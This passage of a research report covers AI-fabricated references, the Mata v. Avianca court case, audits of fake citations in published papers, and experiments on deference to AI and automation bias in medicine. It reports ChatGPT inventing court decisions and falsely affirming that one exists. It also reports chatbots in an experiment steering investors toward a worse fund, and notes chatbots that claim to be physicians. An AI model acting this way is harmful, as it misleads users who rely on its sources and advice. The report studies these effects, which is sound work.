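The fabrication rate depends on the model, the subject and whether the model can search the web. The table gives results for models without search from *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* and from Seifi and Seyfi. It also gives results from two tests with search, including *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which concerns cardiology.

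| | Web search | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | No | Fabricated responses from five models released in 2026 | 35% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | No | Wholly invented references | DeepSeek-V3 8%, GPT-5.3 27%, Grok-4 50% |
| *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* | Yes | Invented references in lists of up to ten | None |
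| *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* | Yes | Invented references when researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists | 17% |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | Yes | Cited web addresses that probably never existed | 3% to 13%, depending on the model |

Newer models still get references wrong when they work from memory. Seifi and Seyfi ran their test in March 2026 and told the models not to fabricate anything. In the biomedical test, the five models from 2026 got every bibliographic detail right in only 32% of responses.

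Search helps more in some cases than in others. All ten references ChatGPT-5 invented in the cardiology test came after the 11th reference in a list, and nine of them concerned one broad, emerging topic. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested how accurately three models with web search wrote reference entries. When the models searched, 84% of the details were right. For recent papers, about 65% were right, although the models ran searches for more than 97% of those papers. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search, but they switched it on through a third-party service that may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

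Models seldom give formal references unless asked. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found none in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for them. Asking a model for ten papers to support an argument that is already written is the kind of task in which it fabricates the most references.

### Invented cases in court

*Mata v. Avianca*, a federal lawsuit in New York, is the best-known example from law. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart on a flight, and in January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss his claim because he had brought it too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions that would help answer this argument. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document without checking the cases.

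Avianca's lawyers replied in March that they could not find most of the cases. The court couldn't find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated text for the missing decisions, and LoDuca filed that too. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of real judges. Judge P. Kevin Castel called its legal analysis gibberish in his June 2023 order.

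Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He found bad faith largely because they continued to stand by the cases after others had questioned them.

Schwartz tried to find *Varghese* and failed. According to the order, he supposed that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get, because he did not think ChatGPT could make up a case. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. So he did check the citation, but he trusted ChatGPT enough to explain away the failed search.

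Many lawyers have repeated the mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, and it held several hundred by the end of 2025. The database cannot show how common the problem is, because it covers only fakes that someone noticed and a court wrote about. Lawyers have good reason to look up the cases their opponents cite, since exposing an invented one can damage the other side, but peer reviewers have no such incentive.

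### Papers that expert reviewers passed

Several groups have searched published papers for references that don't exist. The ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in the table are the main ones for research on language technology.

| | Papers examined | Flagged for a manual check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | Not reported | 100 references in 53 papers (1.1%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | 17,842 | 4,104 references in 2,950 papers | 295 papers (1.7%) |
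| Computing education, 2021 to April 2026 | 5,225 | 464 references | 30 references in 14 papers (0.3%) |

The percentages are not comparable because each group looked for different things in different ways. All three are probably too low, since the methods would have missed some fakes.

The 100 NeurIPS references come from GPTZero, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-generated text. Its software searched for each reference on the web and in academic databases, and its staff then checked those the software could not find. Ansari worked from the company's list and notes, and does not separately estimate how many of the 100 might be real works that are hard to find. The references appeared in 53 papers, each of which had been reviewed by three to five experts. Most of these papers (49) had only one or two fakes, although one had 13.

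Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined papers from the language-technology conferences. They selected references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint site arXiv, then used software to compare the titles with several databases and flag those without a close match. They checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first fake in each paper, and found one in only 10% of the flagged papers. When the software flagged only one reference in a paper, it was a false alarm about 95% of the time, often because the software had misread the page. Of the papers with four flagged references, 61% contained a fake.

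The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.3% to 2.6% of papers. Sakai and colleagues warn that a false reference does not prove that the person citing it used AI. They found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, and any author might have copied the reference from there. They also count some references to real papers as false if the details are badly garbled. But they used the same method for both years, so old kinds of error are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

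Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) set a stricter standard for computing education in *Testing Our Foundations*. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no matching publication and they could show that some of its details were false. Of the 30 references that met this standard, 13 seemed to be entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least one invented or wrong author in each case. All 30 appeared in 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 from 2026 were in only seven publications, so a few careless authors could account for much of the rise.

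Most of the references that first looked suspicious to Denny and colleagues were not fabricated. In one set of 828 they examined closely, 229 were correct in the published paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. The software failed to match 73,968 references to the publisher's records, and the researchers followed up only those that seemed to cite a computing-education venue, so many went unexamined.

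Xu and colleagues measured how common invalid references were before AI could have caused them. They searched 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and had 16 assistants check 2,530 flagged references. About half were real works, 19% were non-academic sources such as websites, and 29% were invalid. An average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Some of the invalid references gave the wrong title for a real paper. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it.

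Zhao and colleagues subtracted this kind of background error in a much larger study of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They treated the share of references they could not match before ChatGPT's release as ordinary error and counted only the later excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of their four collections and 1.9% in the fourth, a site for social science and law preprints. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

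These shares are far below the rates at which models invent references. Authors may discard most of the fakes, or they may take few references from models. The published papers can't show which, because they don't include the fakes that authors removed.

Later screening removes few of the remaining fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Moderators and reviewers seem to reject papers with invented references more often than other papers. References in manuscripts that arXiv rejected were 4.5 times as likely to be invented as those in manuscripts it accepted. But papers with invented references may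 have other faults, so a rejection doesn't mean anyone noticed the references.

### Why reviewers do not look

None of these audits shows that a reference persuaded a reviewer. Lay users in the experiments gave higher trust ratings when they saw citations, but nobody recorded what the conference reviewers looked at or believed. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers did not read the reference lists closely. Two of the NeurIPS fakes were implausible. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and its web address as "to be updated". A reviewer who read that entry is unlikely to have taken it for a real paper.

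Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and kept 94 responses, 30 of them from people who answered as reviewers. Of those 30, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake in a submission. The sample is small, and people who answer a survey about invalid citations may care about the subject more than most. They may also have exaggerated their diligence. As authors, 87% claimed to verify their references, yet 41% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

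One reason is that checking every reference takes a long time. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' audit had 39 references, and in the February 2025 reviewing round each reviewer had an average of 3.9 papers. Looking up every reference would mean about 150 searches, or five hours at two minutes each, on top of judging the research. Many searches would take longer. Xu's 16 assistants needed about a month to check 2,530 references, although they checked each one at least twice. Organisers can also reject late reviewers' own papers, so reviewers would have to take the time from other work.

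Checking references rarely turns up a fake. The papers at EMNLP 2025, the worst affected of the language-technology conferences, had about 178,000 references, and Sakai and colleagues confirmed that 154 of the papers contained at least one fake. A random check would therefore find one of these confirmed fakes in roughly every 1,150 references. The true rate is higher, because the researchers examined only some references and stopped at the first fake in each paper. Even so, on the cost-benefit account of how people decide whether to verify, skipping the list is an understandable choice for each reviewer, but if every reviewer skips it, nobody checks the conference's references.

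Reviewers also miss fabricated references because, by convention, they judge whether the methods are sound and the results new, and assume that authors have read what they cite. In Xu's survey, 91% of respondents said authors were mainly responsible for accurate references, and 3% said reviewers were. But among respondents who used AI tools, 17% had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Authors may also trust a database that copied its entry from another paper. Each person can then reasonably assume that someone before them has seen the source, even though nobody has.

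Having more reviewers does not help if they all make this assumption, because five experts can all judge the experiments without anyone checking the references. Fake references are also hard to notice outside one's own specialty, and Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers often have to assess unfamiliar topics.

### A reader who knew the supposed author

A researcher spotted the errors in a report by Deloitte Australia because he knew the subject. The Australian government had hired the consulting firm, for about A$440,000, to review a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, and it published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He also found other references to works that did not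 exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

A well-known name might have reassured someone outside the field, but Rudge knew what this author wrote about. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model and repaid part of its fee, a sum Ansari puts at A$98,000. The firm and the government department maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

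That defence could be true, since a claim can be correct even when the reference beside it is false. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered questions from a postgraduate orthopaedics exam at an expert level, yet a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. These references appeared with both right and wrong answers. Finding a fake in one of those answers would have been a good reason to distrust its other references, but little evidence that the answer itself was wrong.

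Researchers disagree about how seriously to take fakes in otherwise sound papers. Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their contributions, and recommend corrections over penalties. Ansari argues that such errors do harm, because readers rely on references to show that earlier work exists and supports a claim, and a fake leaves them no source to check. Each position is reasonable for some references. An invented paper in a list of related work may not affect the citing paper's experiments. In *Mata*, the argument rested entirely on the cited decisions, so nothing remained of it once the court found that they did not exist. A medical literature review is closer to the legal case, because the studies it cites are its evidence.

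## Do people defer to AI because they take it for an expert?

Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers in *Mata*, kept trusting ChatGPT after he failed to find one of its cases, because he didn't think it could make one up. An AI can also seem expert because someone labels it "medical AI", or because it claims a credential, as when a chatbot begins "As a physician". In experiments, people tend to expect more of a machine than of an unknown person on factual tasks, but they usually rate advice higher when they think it comes from a doctor or nurse. When chatbots are more persuasive than people in conversation, their arguments seem to explain more of the difference than any belief that the chatbots are experts.

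### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have found two opposite reactions to advice from algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm even when it does better than a human. Their participants became less willing to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, and lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. Logg and colleagues (2019) described algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice on numerical estimates and forecasts when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than another person.

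Aversion and appreciation can both be real, because they arise in different conditions. Aversion is more likely when people have watched the algorithm fail, and appreciation when they haven't and the alternative is a stranger's judgement. In Logg's experiments, appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. A chatbot user who rarely learns which answers were wrong is closer to the conditions that favour appreciation.

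### How sure a machine seems before it says anything

People may also see more confidence in a machine than its behaviour justifies. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on this. In the first, participants looked for a faint striped pattern hidden in one of two images. They then watched "another person" and "a robot" do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed in each choice, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both agents' accuracy and response times in the same way, so neither performed better.

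The table shows average ratings from the five experiments that compared a machine with a person in this way.

| Task | Description of the machine | Participants | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, with human-like behaviour | Robot | 113 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern, with fast, machine-like behaviour | Robot | 109 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding the pattern, with no picture of the agent | Computer algorithm | 56 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
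| Choosing which country has the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 59 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Participants thought the machine was more confident than the person in every task except judging emotions, where there was no significant difference overall. Neither agent spoke, so tone cannot explain the ratings. People may also expect chatbots to be confident, in which case a plain statement would seem surer from a chatbot than from a person. But these experiments used robots and algorithms that only made choices, so they do not show whether the effect extends to written answers.

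Participants also attributed more confidence to agents that responded faster. People often do answer faster when they are confident, but a chatbot can produce a long answer in seconds whether it is right or wrong, so a checker can learn little from its speed.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people saw machines as more confident because they expected them to be more accurate. To test this, they had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each choice. Both algorithms were then right about 65% of the time, without feedback, but participants still rated the previously more accurate one as more confident (58.9 compared with 55.1). So a belief about accuracy can change how much confidence people see in identical behaviour. Such beliefs may be only part of the explanation, because the experiment compared two algorithms rather than a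 machine and a person, and its effect was smaller than most of those in the table.

In another of the experiments, the 52 participants made a choice, saw advice from a person or an algorithm, and could then change their choice. They switched in 29.5% of the cases where the advice differed from their choice, and the researchers report that they switched more often when the advice came from the algorithm. The size of this effect is unclear. If the reported averages are log-odds, as the researchers' method suggests, participants would have switched 87% of the time for the algorithm and 61% for the person, which doesn't fit an overall rate of 29.5%.

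### GPT-5 against human advisors

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which compared GPT-5 with human advisors, looks like stronger evidence of deference to AI. In 83% of cases with GPT-5 and 65% with a human, people ended up with the answer their advisor argued for, though these figures include questions on which they had agreed with the advisor from the start. Among people who disagreed with the advisor in their first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% and human advisors persuaded 50%.

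But the researchers never told people whether their advisor was a machine. Most people who talked to GPT-5 (94%) worked it out. Those who talked to a human were close to chance, and 53% thought they had been talking to an AI. If people deferred to AI as such, those who mistook a human for an AI should have been easier to persuade than those who guessed correctly. In the last conversation, human advisors persuaded about half of the people in both groups (51% and 47%, not a significant difference). This comparison involves only 123 people, who gave their guesses after the conversations, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

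GPT-5 also argued differently from the human advisors. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Even when the researchers assigned them the right answer to argue for, human advisors said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The experiment compares GPT-5 with ordinary, untrained participants who had to argue against the answer they had chosen themselves about half the time.

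Across all four experiments, only 6% of conversations contained an appeal to authority. When the AI advisors made one, they were less likely to persuade someone who disagreed with them. This doesn't show that the appeals put people off, because advisors may have made them when someone was already resisting. The association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the advisors' other tactics and how people had responded.

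### The same advice from a doctor, a nurse or an AI

A cleaner test of perceived expertise keeps the words the same and changes only their stated source, as Hovland and Weiss did with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) did this in two preregistered studies with 2,280 people, published as *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Participants read answers to four patients' questions about topics such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. Depending on their group, they were told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

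People rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a doctor alone had written it, but found it equally easy to understand under every label. In the first study, the doctor label's advantage over the AI label in reliability was small (Cohen's d = 0.28). In the second, people were also more willing to follow advice labelled as a doctor's. Answers labelled as coming from both AI and a doctor still scored below those labelled as a doctor's alone.

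In the second study by Reis and colleagues, the label made no detectable difference to whether participants saved a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. About 19% saved it when the service used doctors, 19% when it used AI and 23% when it used both. This was the only action the researchers measured, and it shows curiosity rather than reliance. Participants were also reading about other people's problems, so nobody had to decide whether to act on the advice.

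Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether people find an AI's advice more credible when it is presented as a specialist. They showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice. The advisor was a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" described as custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system. Across two scenarios, one about diet and one about chest pain, people gave the human nurse's advice an average credibility rating of 3.53 out of 5. The AI nurse's advice averaged 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21, and the difference between the two AIs could easily be chance.

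The specialist label did not make the AI seem more credible than ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from being well known, or that people already assume general chatbots know about health. Each participant saw only one kind of advisor, and the label might matter more to someone choosing between two. It may also appeal more to people who doubt doctors and trust their own judgement about health. Participants like this tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no similar pattern for ChatGPT.

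The content of the advice mattered about as much as who gave it. Participants gave advice that fitted common expectations a credibility score of 3.46, and surprising advice 3.12. The gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. The surprising advice for chest pain was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. All the advice was meant to be accurate, so participants were marking down correct answers because they were unexpected. Because the experiment included no wrong advice, it cannot show which label would lead people to accept more errors.

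### Which human is the AI up against?

These medical studies seem to conflict with Colombatto and Fleming's confidence experiments, but the human in those experiments was just "another participant". Both sets of results make sense if people trust a licensed professional more than an AI and an AI more than a stranger. The type of task may matter too. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes Longoni and colleagues' proposal that people prefer doctors partly because they think an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about their case. That worry would not arise when comparing the populations of two countries.

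Trust in the human expert's profession also seems to affect how much more people defer to the expert than to an AI. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research from 2021 in which participants imagined that they had a tumour or owned shares in oil and gas companies. They could act at once or wait a year, and could revise their first judgement after advice from an AI or a human expert. In both scenarios, they moved further toward the human expert's advice than toward the AI's. The AI influenced medical and financial decisions about equally, but the human expert had more influence on medical decisions. Participants also said they trusted medical professionals more than financial professionals.

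People don't always favor human experts over AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), participants found GPT-4's advice on ethical dilemmas about as useful as that of a *New York Times* columnist. In an experiment by Merkle (2025), people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a professional.

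People who rate AI advice lower can still be misled by it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), doctors diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while doctors with less experience of the task did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had.

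### A chatbot from the bank

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested an institutional label in an experiment where people could lose money by following bad advice. Participants first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A deducted 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, while provider B deducted 6 units and 3%. For someone who put in *x* units each period, the final value was proportional to:

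- (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with provider A
- (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with provider B

The market affects both providers in the same proportion, so one is always better for a given contribution. Provider A is better for contributions up to 66, and provider B for contributions of 67 or more. Each participant's choice therefore had a right answer, but it was hard to see at a glance, and only 64% found it without advice.

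Other participants had to consult an advisor, either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a person. The researchers told each chatbot to promote one provider, chosen at random, and paid human advisors a commission if the investor picked the provider they were promoting. Some investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, might earn a bonus depending on their choice. They did not learn which choice would earn it.

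The table shows the share of investors who chose the better provider.

| Advisor | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

About 65% of investors accepted the bad recommendation from either chatbot, whereas 36% of those without advice chose the worse provider. The two chatbots had almost the same influence, although Greubel and colleagues had expected the bank label to make people more sceptical.

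Despite this result, people may have given weight to the bank's authority. The bank's name may have made the chatbot seem more expert while the bonus made it seem less honest, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Separating them would require a bank chatbot with no financial interest in the choice. The "bank" was also another participant, without a real bank's reputation. The researchers ran each version on different days, although adjusting for differences between the groups did not change the conclusion. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the label could have reduced acceptance of bad advice by several percentage points.

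The arguments seem to account for much of the chatbots' advantage over human advisors. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the advisor was human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisors 4.7. The chatbots' lead in getting their recommendation accepted was 12.2 percentage points. Adjusting for the persuasiveness score reduced it to 2.2 points, although 6.3 points remained when the researchers also adjusted for features of the advisors' language. GPT-5 mini may favour its own way of arguing, since it wrote the chatbots' side of the conversations it rated. Both chatbots and human advisors rarely appealed to their own expertise.

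### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

None of these experiments directly tested the effect of a chatbot claiming a credential for itself. The researchers described the AI nurse and the bank's chatbot to participants, who had no reason to doubt the descriptions. When a chatbot writes "As a physician", the claim comes from the chatbot itself, which might persuade users who take it literally and make more sceptical users suspicious. Researchers could test this by giving people the same mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the claim, and comparing how many of each kind they accept.

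The experiments with labels suggest that the effect would depend on whether users thought they were talking to a human. Landrum's participants found advice more credible when they thought a human nurse had given it, but the label "nurse" did not make advice more credible overall when they knew the advisor was an AI. A chatbot that passed for a real nurse might therefore gain more trust than one that openly called itself an AI nurse.

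California has restricted claims of this kind in healthcare. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) on October 11, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025). State law already prohibited people from using terms or letters that falsely imply a licence to practise a health profession. The bill applies this prohibition to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers both how they advertise a system and what the system does, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). An earlier version banned implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice and made each use of a prohibited term a separate violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

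The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, said it would help people, particularly children and the elderly, tell a member of their care team from a chatbot. Landrum's results give this aim some support. But the law prohibits false signs of a licence, and a chatbot can give wrong medical advice without claiming to have one. The law's reach beyond explicit titles is less clear. In *The AI Doctor Is Out*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green interprets it as covering explicit claims such as "I'm Dr. Smith" and subtler cues such as letters after a name, professional terminology and even conversational tone. On that reading, a company could break the law because its chatbot sounds like a doctor, even without claiming to be one.

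## Are trained professionals protected from automation bias?

Doctors can check AI advice in ways a patient may not be able to, by comparing it with the scan, the patient's notes and their own training, but this only partly protects them when the advice is wrong. Experienced doctors usually resist wrong advice better than novices, but in one experiment even radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Doctors can still do better with AI than without it if its advice is right often enough, and in several trials they did.

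### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit computers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. A pilot makes an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, and an error of omission by overlooking a fuel leak because no warning sounded.

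A false acceptance rate covers only errors of commission, because when an aid fails to warn people of a problem, there is no claim for them to accept. Errors of omission also happen with chatbots. The people who planned events with an AI's help, for example, tended to overlook the step that researchers had removed from its plan.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and attributed both kinds of error largely to how people divide their attention. People doing several tasks at once give less attention to one that a machine usually does well. They may not look at the information that would reveal the machine's mistake, or they may look without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

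People may follow a system because they think its judgement is better than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A professional's knowledge might give her the confidence to overrule the system, but it can't help her with a detail she never looked at. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI, describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether inexperience, mental load and time pressure consistently make automation bias worse.

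### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what seemed to be a new AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. There was no working AI, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

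The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
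| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. The drop from 80% to 20% therefore combines the help novices got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He concludes that the study shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening. The high error rate could have made the effect look larger, but it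 could also have made it look smaller, because radiologists who see many errors have more chances to become suspicious.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so very experienced readers may be more susceptible to the bias than these results suggest.

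Wrong advice can also leave professionals worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than when they worked unaided. This may partly reflect a tendency to trust advice from any source, since wrong advice in *Do as AI say* also did harm when it was attributed to a human expert.

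### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time when the AI had marked nothing. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict this. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

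Results from actual screening are more reassuring. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard screening. If the AI had caused radiologists to overlook many cancers they would otherwise have found, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was no higher with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so individual radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did.

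Relying on AI could also weaken the skills that professionals need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The researchers did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the mix of patients or the season might explain the fall.

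### Flawed advice from language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors follow a language model's mistakes. According to Sánchez, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions when they wished. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), identifies the model as ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's ordinary suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

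The doctors who received the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though they had taken the course and did not have to consult the model. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Doctors can also benefit too little from a model that is usually right. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with their usual resources, and some also had GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that some doctors had asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test these explanations.

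The 46 doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gained more, going from 70.8% accuracy unaided to 82.6% with a language model. The researchers also compared results by whether the doctors judged that the citation supported the advice. The table covers cases where either the doctor's first answer or the model's was right, but not both. The last column gives d′, which measures how well the doctors told right advice from wrong.

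| | Doctors who were wrong and adopted right advice | Doctors who were right and gave way to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 0.99 |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 0.35 |

When advice had a supporting citation, doctors followed it much more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. The citations may not explain all of this, because they were not assigned at random and wrong advice that seems to have a source may be more plausible in other ways. Still, opening a source would not have protected these doctors if it appeared to support the wrong answer.

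### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a model to present its advice. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

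The last two columns show how often radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's diagnosis or the first one on its list. They cover cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

| Format | Accuracy of the model's first diagnosis | Radiologists agreed, both right | Radiologists agreed, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
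| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than unaided radiologists and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to radiologists being better able to judge whether the model was right. This explanation fits the comparison with the list, but not the comparison with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. Part of the difference in accuracy between these two groups may come from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

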